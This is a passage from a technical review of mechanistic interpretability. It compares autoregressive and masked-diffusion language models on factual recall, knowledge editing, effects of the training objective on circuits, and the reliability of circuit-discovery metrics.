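The relation alone accounts for 84% of the layer's effect. But the estimate of 0.199 has a standard error of 0.044, so the true share could be from about half to all of it. Masking the subject leaves the relation visible, so the trace detects only the part of the relation's signal that depends on the subject. The trace doesn't directly show that the subject's vector encodes which relation the question is about.

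A test on Dream provides more direct evidence of that. Guo and colleagues took the vector at an entity's name in a question and used it to choose among four statements about that entity, each giving a different relation, such as a film's director or composer. When the question named one entity, they chose the right statement 54% of the time using the vector after layer 0. After they subtracted what the relation words had contributed through attention, accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Subtracting the contributions of random words had almost no effect.

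Replacing the relation's contribution with one from a different relation raised the rate at which the vector selected the statement for that other relation from 15% to 56%. The subject's vector clearly contains the relation, but the first layer isn't the only source of that information. Two layers later, accuracy after the subtraction was 35%, which suggests that further attention restored some of the missing information. The test shows only what the vector contains, not how much the model relies on it to answer a question.

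Guo and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they traced facts in Dream. Early attention at the subject recovered about 0.25, but the effect was spread over layers 0 to 5 instead of concentrated in layer 0. Dream also had a second attention effect at the relation's position in layers 18 to 23. This second effect may be left over from Qwen, since autoregressive models bring in the relation after they enrich the subject, but nobody has traced its origin.

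In LLaDA, the mechanism also works in reverse, from answer to subject. When Guo and colleagues masked the subject and left the answer visible, the early effects moved to the answer's position, where attention in layer 0 recovered about 0.45. LLaDA therefore seems to use the same early layers whether the visible entity is to the left or right of the blank.

### A false second peak

The two steps differ in how concentrated they are. Layer-0 attention, the first step, has a substantial effect on its own, whereas no single MLP in LLaDA recovers more than about 0.03. Restoring layers 0 to 8 together recovers 0.936. The first step may still be distributed across the layer's 32 attention heads, which the researchers didn't test separately.

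Using ten-layer windows also produced a peak in LLaDA's layers 18 to 25 that looked like a second retrieval of the fact, but it was only the sum of many small effects. The table compares what the MLPs recovered together with the most their separate effects could add up to, at 0.03 each.

| MLPs restored | Most the separate effects could add up to | Recovered together |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 8 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
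| Layers 18 to 25 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Adding up the separate effects explains the late peak but not the early one. The early MLPs have a much larger combined effect than that sum, so they are neither redundant nor independent. They seem to build up a signal that is useful only once there is enough of it. Part of the difference could come from measuring probability, which may barely change until the evidence for an answer is strong enough to compete with the alternatives.

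The late layers still matter because the fact has to pass through them. When the researchers restored layers 0 to 8 but kept the subject's vectors in layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values, recovery fell from 0.946 to 0.019. Most of the information stays at the subject's position until about layer 25, then moves to the blank over the next few layers.

Park and Jo used ten-layer windows, so their results can't show whether one layer or many produced the early site. Guo and colleagues found support for an early site in LLaDA but report no matching single-layer test on an autoregressive model. Single MLPs also had little effect in GPT-2 XL, so their tiny effects in LLaDA are not evidence that diffusion training spread the lookup across layers.

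### Layers, tokens and denoising steps

A third study of LLaDA seems to contradict the shared location. In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) followed recall over eight denoising steps. They restored one layer at one step and measured how much the answer's probability rose at later steps. The effect was strongest in the residual stream at layers 8 to 19, during the second and third steps. MLPs and attention had much smaller effects on their own, and they conclude that the early MLP site of autoregressive models disappears.

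The traces are easier to reconcile than that conclusion suggests. Yao and colleagues restored one MLP at a time, which had little effect in GPT-2 XL either. The residual stream at layers 8 to 19 also contains whatever the earlier MLPs have added, so we would expect a strong effect there if the lookup happens in layers 1 to 8. Their trace averages over only eight facts, but it shows when in denoising a fact becomes available, which the other two studies couldn't show because they traced a single pass.

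The strength of the early effect is harder to reconcile. In LLaDA, Guo and colleagues recovered 0.92 from the early MLPs, but Park and Jo's peaks were between 14% and 49%. One difference is that Guo and colleagues restored every subject token, while Park and Jo restored one at a time, so much of the apparently missing effect could be at the other subject tokens in the same layers. With bidirectional attention, each subject token can attend to the whole name and the relation, so the last token has no advantage over the others.

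The two studies also corrupted the subject differently, one with masks and the other with noise, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Guo and colleagues found that edits at the first subject token in LLaDA succeeded almost as often as edits at the last (97.5% against 98.2%). But edits can work in places where the model doesn't normally recall the fact, so this is weak evidence that recall happens at the first token. Repeating Park and Jo's comparison with all the subject tokens restored together would show how much of the gap between the two kinds of model remains.

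Early attention also affects factual recall in autoregressive models. Meng and colleagues found a clear effect at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and Park and Jo found one in Qwen as well as in the diffusion model Dream. In a diffusion model, unlike an autoregressive one, this attention can also bring in a relation that comes after the subject.

### Reworded and reversed questions

A shared location lets researchers start editing at the sites they already use in autoregressive models. But if the lookup depends on the wording and direction of a question, as Guo and colleagues argue, an edit fitted to one sentence may not work for other questions about the same fact. They therefore fit each edit to many masked versions of the sentence. Some versions hide part of the relation, and others add text before or after it. Further versions show the new answer and hide the subject to cover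 reverse questions.

If an edit moves Messi to Inter Miami, a reverse question would ask who plays for Inter Miami. Guo and colleagues tested such questions by checking whether the model ranked the newly correct subject above the old one:

| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, with parts of the relation hidden | 63.2% | 83.6% |

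Bidirectional attention lets the model answer a question from either side, but a forward edit doesn't help with the reverse question because that question's keys barely activate the edit. On reverse questions in LLaDA, a forward edit had an activation $\alpha$ of only 0.08, and adding a reverse edit raised this to 0.56. In earlier published work, autoregressive editors gained less than three points on reverse questions, though those results used other models and other edits.

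Forward edits could fail even if the keys didn't contain the relation, because "Messi" and "Inter Miami" are different entities and so would have different keys. Reworded questions are a better test because they keep the same entity. Hiding parts of the relation during fitting raised success on reworded questions from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream, as the account predicts.

But in a separate set of LLaDA edits, hiding parts of the relation left the activation on reworded questions almost unchanged, at 0.61 to 0.62, while the effect on the answer more than doubled. Most of that improvement must therefore have come from a better value, not from a key that matched the reworded questions more closely. This weakens the case that differences between keys are the main obstacle to making edits work on reworded questions.

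Guo and colleagues also combined their method with Park and Jo's correction, and the two largely addressed different failures. They tested LLaDA on 2,272 questions that it got completely wrong before editing, this time letting it write its own answers. With the combined method, 51% of answers to the original prompts were at least partly right, up from 33% with their method alone. On reworded questions, the figure rose from 26% to 44%, so most of those answers were still wrong.

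## How much of the difference is due to the training objective

The training objective could explain the weaker recall site in LLaDA and Dream, and the weaker specialists and early-layer activity that Kong and colleagues found, but none of these comparisons changed only the objective. The best evidence of its own effect comes from small models and from training methods that combine features of both kinds of model.

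### What changes along with the objective

Besides the loss, autoregressive and diffusion models usually differ in attention mask, training data and the number of passes they take to write an answer. They may also start from different weights, whose influence can persist when one type of model is converted into the other. Their inputs also differ, because an ordinary autoregressive model never receives mask symbols.

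This last difference can matter a good deal. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) describes a diffusion model that adds its preliminary predictions to the input at each blank, so at every blank it has some information about what the others are likely to contain. Removing these predictions from the input raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at 50% masking from 69 to 214.

The table shows which factors the main studies hold fixed. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026), in the last row, covers BERT-style models and controls more of these factors than the other studies do.

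| Study | Attention mask | Data | Starting weights | Passes | Form of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Differs | Differs | Shared | Differs | Differs |
| Goel and colleagues | Differs | Differs | Shared by Qwen and Dream only | Differs | Differs |
| Park and Jo, two main pairs | Differs | Differs | Shared by Qwen and Dream only | Same | Differs |
| Catruna and Radoi | Differs | Same | Random in both | Same | Differs |
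| Touchent and de la Clergerie | Differs for part of training | Same | Shared | Same | Same when tested |

Even the matched small models of Catruna and Radoi differ in both loss and attention mask. The autoregressive models also get nearly three times as many training targets in the same number of steps, because they learn from every token while the diffusion models learn only from masked ones, which make up just over a third of the text under the masking schedule used. A mechanism could therefore be weaker in a diffusion model partly because the model had fewer training targets, although these diffusion models learned induction earlier than the autoregressive ones.

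### One prediction task or many

There are still good reasons to expect the objective to have an effect of its own. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, explain that the masked diffusion loss is equivalent to an autoregressive loss averaged over every possible order of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\sigma}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} -\log p_\theta\left(x^{\sigma_i} \mid x^{\sigma_1},\dots,x^{\sigma_{i-1}}\right)\right]$$

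Here $\sigma$ is a random ordering of the $L$ positions. A six-token sentence has 720 possible orderings, and an autoregressive model uses only one of them, left to right. When it trains on "She locked the door before leaving", it always predicts "door" from "She locked the". LLaDA masks tokens at random, so it predicts "door" from only those three words in one of every 140 draws on average.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, suggest that this repetition helps autoregressive models learn efficiently. Every update reinforces the same prediction task, so the model can specialise in it, while a diffusion model has to generalise across many token orders. Their hypothesis concerns specialising in a task, not the specialisation of heads and MLPs.

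The hypothesis could extend to components, since random masking often hides the token that a specialised head depends on. However, many tasks could produce many sharp circuits, as the bidirectional induction circuit shows.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested another effect of training on text in many orders. They trained autoregressive models of 278 million parameters for 100 epochs, using between 1 and 16 fixed orderings of the text. Each increase in the number of orderings lowered the loss on new text and delayed overfitting. With 16 orderings, the loss approached that of a diffusion model. Randomly dropping attention weights or hiding input tokens did not produce this improvement. Variety of order therefore seems to explain much of the diffusion models' advantage when data are scarce, but the experiment did not measure how many components the models used.

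The objective can also determine which weights change. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer. When an autoregressive model trains on "Ada Okafor", it strengthens the link that predicts "Okafor" from "Ada". A masked model is sometimes given "Okafor" and must predict "Ada", which strengthens the reverse link. The objective is the likely cause because it determines which word is given and which is predicted, although the attention mask differs too. A one-layer model can't show how this difference affects the depth at which computation happens.

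### Averaging over text the model can't see

A diffusion model can often use the text after a blank to fill it, while an autoregressive model never can. Suppose the text is "She □ the door before □" and the last word is equally likely to be "leaving" or "entering". In sentences ending in "leaving", the first blank is "locked" 90% of the time and "unlocked" 10% of the time. In sentences ending in "entering", the percentages are reversed.

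If the last word is visible, the uncertainty about the first blank is 0.33 nats. If it is hidden, the model has to average over both endings:

$$P(\text{locked}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

The uncertainty is now 0.69 nats, more than twice as high. *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models* calls this difference an entropy gap. Kong and colleagues used the same kind of gap to sort their tasks into prefix-dominant and global ones. Real text has far more than two possible endings. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ ways to fill in ten unknown tokens, so a model can't add up the possibilities one by one.

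An autoregressive model learns to predict the average at every position. A diffusion model learns it only when the text to the right is hidden, and much of its training is on the easier task of predicting words when some of that text is visible. Filling in blanks over several passes can approximate the average, but according to the same study, it can also increase uncertainty when the model relies on later words it generated itself.

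This difference might affect circuits because an autoregressive model has to condense the text so far into whatever helps predict the rest. Goel and colleagues similarly expected next-token training to favour recent tokens and denoising to favour representations of the whole sequence.

A 2026 workshop study, *Objective-Induced Conditional Mismatch in Sequence Diffusion Models*, compared three objectives: next-token prediction, symmetric masking that treats all positions alike, and masking that hides later positions more often. In the models trained with symmetric masking, residual-stream vectors pointed more evenly in all directions, and the models compressed their context less. They also had weaker directional OV circuits. An OV circuit is the part of an attention head that determines what the head writes, given the token it attends to.

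Masking later positions more often partly restored the directional structure and improved predictions from a prompt. Suppose each word in a six-word sentence is hidden with probability 0.5. The chance of hiding only the last two words is then 1.6%. If the probabilities are instead 0.2 for the first two words, 0.5 for the middle two and 0.8 for the last two, the average is still 0.5, but the chance rises to 10.2%. The model is therefore trained more often to predict later words from earlier ones, as an autoregressive model always is.

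This is some of the most direct evidence that the objective affects attention heads, because changing where the masks are placed doesn't require changing the attention mask, the data or the starting weights. But the study's abstract describes the restoration as partial and doesn't give its size. Weaker OV circuits also don't show that a task uses more heads, since a few heads could still perform the whole task with weaker outputs.

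### Changing the loss and the attention mask separately

Xue and colleagues varied the loss while keeping causal attention. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small, feeding in the tokens in shuffled order and indicating the position of the next token to predict. Causal attention then applies to the shuffled order, so a model can use tokens from either side of the one it is predicting, as long as they come earlier in the shuffle.

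The any-order model learned much more slowly at first than the left-to-right model, but so did a model that used a single random order throughout training. An order that shuffled words only within short blocks gave intermediate results. Using the same order throughout training therefore doesn't fully explain the left-to-right model's advantage, since the order also has to suit the language. A perfect model would reach the same loss with every order, so these results reflect how hard each order is to learn.

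When 10% of the any-order model's training examples used left-to-right order, the model became much better at predicting in that order and even improved at predicting in other orders.

Xue and colleagues then compared causal and bidirectional attention for any-order prediction. With bidirectional attention, a prediction depends only on the visible words and their positions, but with causal attention it also depends on the order in which the words enter the model. For a six-word sentence, this raises the number of distinct prediction tasks from 192 to 1,956. The causal models predicted text less well, but averaging their predictions over several input orders closed the gap. The attention mask can therefore make learning harder even when the loss function stays the same.

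The remaining combination is left-to-right prediction with bidirectional attention. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) built such a model by masking everything after the text so far and training it to predict all the masked tokens together. When generating text, the model keeps only the next token and discards the other predictions. The table shows its percentage accuracy on four kinds of puzzle, including Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes.

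| Model | Attention | Order when writing | Sudoku, from nothing | Sudoku, partly filled | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoregressive | Causal | Left to right | 27.4 | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| Left to right, predicting many tokens | Bidirectional | Left to right | 78.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Masked diffusion | Bidirectional | Random | 40.5 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Masked diffusion | Bidirectional | Most confident first | 86.4 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

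The left-to-right model in the second row and the diffusion model both have bidirectional attention and mask symbols in their input. When the diffusion model writes in random order, the left-to-right model does better on three of the four tasks. This fits the idea that a model benefits from specialising in one order, although the left-to-right model also has the advantage of writing in the order it was trained on. The diffusion model, which is trained with random masking, does better on Countdown, one of the tasks where Kong and colleagues found the largest change in circuits.

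Another experiment changed only the loss. He and colleagues trained bidirectional left-to-right models on 36 by 36 Sudoku grids, varying the number of blanks in the input. Adding blanks improved the results when the loss required the model to predict all of them, but worsened the results when the loss covered only the next token. The training objective therefore combines at least two factors, the order of prediction and the number of unknown tokens the model has to predict together. An autoregressive model can be trained to predict several unknown tokens together without random masking.

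Some larger models also combine features of both kinds. *WeDLM* (2025) trains a converted diffusion model with strictly causal attention by moving the visible tokens ahead of the blanks, partly because bidirectional attention is a poor match for the representations inherited from a causal model. If that is right, some of the reorganisation in Dream could be an adjustment to its new attention mask. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model like WeDLM, which has the masked loss but keeps the causal mask, also moves its work on Countdown to the early layers.

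Block diffusion combines the two methods differently. The models in *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) generate text in blocks, with the same mix of causal and bidirectional attention as DiffusionGemma. This would be ordinary autoregression if each block were one token, and full diffusion if one block covered the whole text. Varying the block size could show whether circuits change gradually between the two, but it would not isolate the effect of the loss, because the attention mask changes with the block size.

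Other parts of the loss can shape a model's representations too. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained autoregressive models and diffusion models with block-causal attention, some of them with an added module tied to more than 33,000 human-readable concepts. In both families, representations matched these concepts more closely as training compute increased. A model can therefore learn cleanly separated concepts under either objective if its training rewards them. The result doesn't show how cleanly the two kinds of model separate concepts without that reward.

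### What happens in the layers

The experiments that best separate the effects of the loss and the attention mask measured prediction quality, speed or accuracy, so they don't show which layers perform the computation. Comparisons that do look at layers change the loss and the mask together.

In 2019, before today's diffusion models, Voita and colleagues compared transformers trained for translation, next-token prediction and masked prediction. In the next-token model, information about the input decreased through the layers as the prediction formed. In the masked model, each token's vector first gained information about its context and partly lost the token's identity, then recovered the identity in the layers near the top.

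*Layer by Layer* (2025) found that many networks, especially autoregressive transformers, compress information in their middle layers. This fits the idea that next-token training makes a model condense its context. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes that paper as showing that the training objective determines whether the most useful representations are in the middle layers or spread more evenly. The objective is a plausible cause, but GPT-style and BERT-style models also differ in their attention masks.

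The manual also reports that Liu and colleagues found the clearest information about word meaning in layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers, while BERT-style models tend to have it in later layers. So bidirectional attention and masked training don't always move information to earlier layers. But information about word meaning may be in different layers from the computation for a task such as Countdown.

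Touchent and de la Clergerie offer the best evidence about layers. They continued training a 22-layer BERT-style model on French medical text. One copy used masked prediction throughout. The other switched to next-token prediction with a causal mask for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked prediction for another billion. Both finished as bidirectional models with the same input format, so any lasting difference came from the next-token phase.

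The researchers measured how much the copies' representations differed at each layer and divided this by the difference between two masked models with different random seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the middle and deep layers. A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large change, because random seeds may have little effect on early layers. The middle and deep layers changed heavily under both kinds of training, despite their low ratios.

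Freezing some of the layers gives better evidence that the detour's benefit depends on changes in the early layers. The detour raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9% to 61.6%. The score was only 59.3% when the researchers froze layers 0 to 7 during the next-token phase, but 61.2% when they froze layers 8 to 14 instead.

But the early layers didn't produce the benefit by themselves. On the task with the largest gap, copying these layers from the detour model into the masked model made the score slightly worse, and copying the middle layers recovered only 35% of the gap. The early layers probably changed in ways that were useful only together with later changes. This matters for circuit studies because the layers that have to change during training may not be the ones that hold the resulting ability.

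Kong and colleagues also found their largest changes in the early layers, but the two effects aren't the same, because the training regime changed in opposite directions. In the medical models, a period of next-token training changed the early layers of a masked model, while Dream went from next-token to masked training. Together, the studies suggest that early layers are sensitive to a change of regime in either direction. The medical study also can't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the attention mask and the larger number of training targets in next-token prediction. The paper attributes the early changes to the larger number of targets.

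The Ettin models would be a good place to look for more evidence. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of masked and next-token models with up to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair share the same data and architecture, and differ only in the loss and the attention mask. Switching a model to the other kind of training for 50 billion tokens did not bring it level with one trained that way from the start. For example, a masked model with 400 million parameters beat a converted next-token model with 1 billion on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The pairs, with more than 200 public checkpoints, would support a much fairer comparison of circuits than Qwen and LLaDA. But the loss and the attention mask change together, so the pairs can't separate their effects. The masked models also hide a fixed share of tokens,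 so they are not diffusion models.

### A two-by-two experiment

To isolate the objective, researchers would need to train four models, one for each combination of loss and attention mask. Smaller studies have already built a version of each:

| | Causal attention | Bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right loss | Ordinary GPT | The next-token Sudoku model of He and colleagues |
| Random-order loss | The any-order GPT of Xue and colleagues | A model like LLaDA |

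All four models would need the same training data, model size and number of training targets. Each would also need to receive mask symbols in its input and answer in a single pass. Training each model with several random seeds would show how much circuits vary by chance.

Some of these conditions are awkward to meet. With bidirectional attention, left-to-right training has to hide all the later text, so each pass can train only one next-token prediction. An ordinary GPT trains a prediction at every position, so it would need to skip most of its targets to keep the number of predictions equal. The causal random-order model has to receive its visible tokens before the blanks so that it can use text to the right of a blank. The attention factor would then test whether visible tokens can all attend to one another, not whether the model has access to later text.

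Researchers could then remove heads in growing groups and count how many each model needs to keep 80% of its performance on the names task. These invented counts show what different causes would look like:

| Cause of the wider spread | Left-to-right, causal | Left-to-right, bidirectional | Random-order, causal | Random-order, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
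| The attention mask | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Both, separately | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Only the combination | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the four counts were equal, the differences between large models would more likely come from their data, starting weights, number of passes or amount of training. The depth of the computation may follow a different pattern, so it needs to be measured separately, on both Countdown and the names task. For example, the loss could determine how many heads a task uses while the attention mask determines which layers they are in.

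Researchers could test the order-specialisation hypothesis with fewer resources and no diffusion model. They could train causal models on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 orderings, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did, and compare the models' circuits for the same left-to-right task. If specialisation in one order produces specialised heads, the task should need more heads as the number of orderings grows.

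## What circuit evidence can and cannot show about mechanism

An attribution map ranks a model's connections by how much they seem to affect an answer. A claim about mechanism is the stronger claim that a group of components performs a specific computation and that the model relies on it. In a comparison like the one between Qwen and Dream, the claim is also that training produced the computation. The table lists the steps from an attribution map to a claim about mechanism, with the evidence that Kong and colleagues offer for a new early-layer mechanism on Countdown.

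| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence on Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| These connections affect the answer | High scores on a stated pair of prompts | Maps for two pairs of models |
| The finding doesn't depend on the settings | Similar maps with other contrasts, budgets and step counts | Depth pattern holds across budgets |
| The model needs these components | Ablation with matched controls | Accuracy falls from 91.2% to 35.2% |
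| These components are enough | Good performance with everything else corrupted | Faithfulness of about 0.6 |
| They do a particular job | Analysis of weights and signals, tests on other tasks | Logit-lens readings |
| Training created the mechanism | The same tests on the parent model | Attribution only |

### Settings that change the map

On the names task, replacing the second "John" with a third name removes both the repetition and the information about which name repeats. Replacing it with "Mary" changes only which name repeats. Components that only detect that a name repeats behave the same on the original prompt and the "Mary" version, so this comparison leaves them out of the circuit map.

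This contrast doubled the edge overlap between Qwen and Dream, to 0.390. The increase supports the claim that Dream kept much of Qwen's circuit, since the two circuits overlap more in the part that picks the name. But it also means that the overlap depends on the contrast used, so a single figure can't describe a pair of models.

The Countdown contrast changes the target and also shuffles the numbers, so the map may include components that track position as well as those that do arithmetic. A harder contrast would change only the target. Even if that doubled the overlap on Countdown, from 0.008 to 0.016, the gap between the tasks would probably remain.

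Kong and colleagues also varied the edge budget from 50 to 1,000 connections. The depth patterns held throughout, but the specific connections changed. The cut-off can reverse a comparison. Among the top 1,000 connections, Qwen and Dream overlap far more on the names task than on Countdown, but among the top 30 they overlap less on the names task.

Average depth is less sensitive to the budget because one connection can replace another in the same layers without changing the average. But a map of 50 connections isn't a circuit. Even 800 connections did not form an unbroken route from input to output, which is one reason Kong and colleagues settled on 1,000.

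A more serious problem is that Dream's centre of gravity on Semantic Infilling varies with the number of denoising steps. It is 3.8 with three steps but between 10 and 11 with two or four, and the paper's fifth and latest version does not explain the difference.

The missing phrase is three tokens long in Dream's tokenization, so with three steps the model can fill one token per step. With two steps, it has to fill two tokens in one of them, and with four it has one more step than it needs. It is hard to see why both changes would move the centre by almost seven layers, to nearly the same place. One of the figures may be a mistake, or the two analyses may have used different settings.

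Positive and negative scores could also produce a jump like this by cancelling out, if researchers add them with their signs. Suppose layer 4 has a total attribution of 10 and layer 20 has 6. The centre of gravity is then 10. If layer 20 also gains harmful connections worth −6, its total becomes zero and the centre falls to 4, even though layer 20 is doing more than before. Recomputing the centre with absolute values would show whether this happened.

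Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the case for a large early shift rests mainly on Countdown.

### Which prompts the map describes

Kong and colleagues analysed only examples that both models in a pair solved, which on Countdown were about 20% of the problems. If the diffusion model's 91.2% accuracy in the ablation test applies to the same set, that model solved roughly another 70% that its parent did not, and the maps leave those problems out.

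An autoregressive model can solve the remaining problems from left to right. An early shift appears even on these problems, which is somewhat surprising and suggests that Dream uses its early layers for Countdown whether or not the problem demands much planning.

The wording of a prompt can affect the circuit found as much as its difficulty does. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* mapped a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits for the names task and Greater-Than also depended on the template, in both GPT-2 small and a small Pythia model.

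Changing the template within one model can therefore reduce overlap about as much as conversion does on Countdown. Kong and colleagues give Qwen and Dream the same template, so wording can't explain the difference between their two maps. But the maps describe only that wording, so conversion may have preserved the circuit for "gave a toy to" and rebuilt the one for another wording of the same task.

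Scores also vary between prompts with the same template. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the names task, with no gradient approximation, and still found large variation between prompts. The average used to choose a map's connections may therefore describe few individual prompts well. In another comparison, they changed how they averaged the scores and what they substituted for removed activations, and the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.086, almost the same as the 0.088 between LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA on the names task.

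Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data, which need not take much compute here. Kong and colleagues needed fewer than 10 GPU-hours per model, and a researcher who saved the scores for each prompt could resample them without running the model again. This would give every overlap and centre of gravity an error bar.

### What removing components shows

Zero ablation can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the problem isn't limited to unusual cases. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families and found that zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons".

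The controls in the Countdown ablation make it unlikely that removing arbitrary components would have done the same damage. But the top-ranked components may have larger outputs than the random ones, so zeroing them may disturb the residual stream more. Replacing each output with the one from a prompt with a different target would avoid much of this problem, because the later layers would receive ordinary values containing the wrong information.

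Tests of whether a circuit is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour have similar weaknesses. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, rescored the names circuit in GPT-2 small using different kinds of ablation. Its faithfulness score changed when they ablated connections instead of components. Resampling components outside the circuit gave systematically lower scores than replacing them with averages, and scores rose when more prompts were used to compute those averages. They argue that the researchers who found this circuit might have settled on a different one, and so on a different account of the algorithm, if they had used other methods.

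The 1,000 connections that Kong and colleagues keep have a faithfulness of about 0.6, well below the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. The scoring method may explain the shortfall, so it doesn't establish that the rest of the computation is spread thinly over the network. On the names task in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by the logit difference, while circuits chosen by direct activation patching soon passed 0.8, so the missing part was evidently concentrated enough for a better method to find.

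Bayat Makou and colleagues found a larger gap when they compared EAP-IG with ACDC, an older method that tests connections by intervening on them directly. In the four larger of their five models, ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. To match ACDC, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections. EAP-IG can therefore rank many important connections correctly and still produce a small circuit that lacks some the task needs.

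Separate faithfulness scores for each model and task would be more useful than a single figure of 0.6. If Dream spreads its computation over more connections than Qwen does, its top 1,000 connections should recover less of its performance. Researchers could also add connections until both models reached 0.85 and compare the totals. This would measure how distributed the computation is more directly than the logit gaps do, though it would still assume that EAP-IG works equally well on both kinds of model.

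A complement test keeps everything in the model except the circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) found uniformly low scores for complements, which suggests that the circuits contained something necessary. But a circuit and its complement can both score badly, in which case neither accounts for the behaviour on its own. On two sets of exam questions, random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 instead of zero, so these scores need a random baseline too.

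### Overlap and function

Even if two circuit maps were perfectly stable and faithful, their overlap would be a poor guide to whether the circuits do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by running the circuit for one task on another. One task was to name a country from its capital, and the other was to name a word's category, such as gems for diamonds. The circuits' component overlap was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. In another comparison, a circuit with 90% of the components of the known names circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

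Which connections two circuits share can matter more than how many they share. The connection from the input to the first MLP is often crucial, and a circuit without it may fail no matter how many others it contains. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated across all pairs of tasks (0.83 for connections and 0.86 for components), but the correlation came largely from the extremes. Near-zero overlap usually went with near-zero faithfulness, while moderate overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

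By that standard, the tiny overlap between Qwen and Dream on Countdown is more informative than the moderate overlap on the names task. However, Hanna and colleagues often found edge overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 between unrelated tasks in the same model. LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, which supposedly share a preserved circuit for the names task, have an overlap of 0.088 on it, within that range. The circuits and models differ in size, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the overlap score alone is not enough to support the claim that the circuit was preserved.

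High overlap can also come from components that do general work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that removing a task's circuit of heads and MLPs hurt performance on other tasks as much as on that one. The circuits were necessary by the usual test but not specific to their task. Removing circuits made of individual neurons did far more damage to their own task than to any other, but repeating the search for the same task turned up few of the same neurons.

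The same may be true of the shared connections that Kong and colleagues regard as the core of the names circuit. Deleting them and testing the model on Greater-Than and Countdown would show whether they serve the names task in particular or whether the model needs them for tasks in general.

Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that they have different functions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for different groups of inputs, then tested each circuit on the other groups. When they used EAP-IG to find the circuits, those large enough to keep half the model's accuracy did only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points better on their own group than on the others.

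Converted models allow a similar test because their components correspond to the parent's. A researcher could keep only the connections from Qwen's map intact in Dream and corrupt the rest. If Dream still did the names task about as well as it does with only the connections from its own map, it could still use the old route, however little the two maps overlap. If the theory is right, Dream should do worse on Countdown with Qwen's connections than with its own. This would test where the route runs, but the components along it might have changed what they output.

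### Two circuits that fit equally well

Sometimes the evidence can't distinguish between two circuits, even in principle. For example, a model might have two heads that affect its answer to "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to". The first subtracts 1 from the score of any name that appears twice, and the second adds 1 to the score of any name that appears once. All names start at zero, and the task metric is Mary's lead over John, capped at 1.

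| Heads kept | Mary's score | John's score | Mary's lead over John, capped | Mary's lead over Peter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each head alone is a circuit that scores perfectly on the task metric. The two circuits are the same size and have no components in common, but they suggest different algorithms. One eliminates the repeated name, and the other selects the name that occurs once. Averaging over more prompts of this type can't distinguish between the two circuits.

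Comparing Mary with Peter shows that the first head alone can't fully explain how the model chooses Mary. Peter's score is zero because he isn't in the text, and only the second head puts Mary ahead of him. The complete model also uses the first head, which pushes John below Peter.

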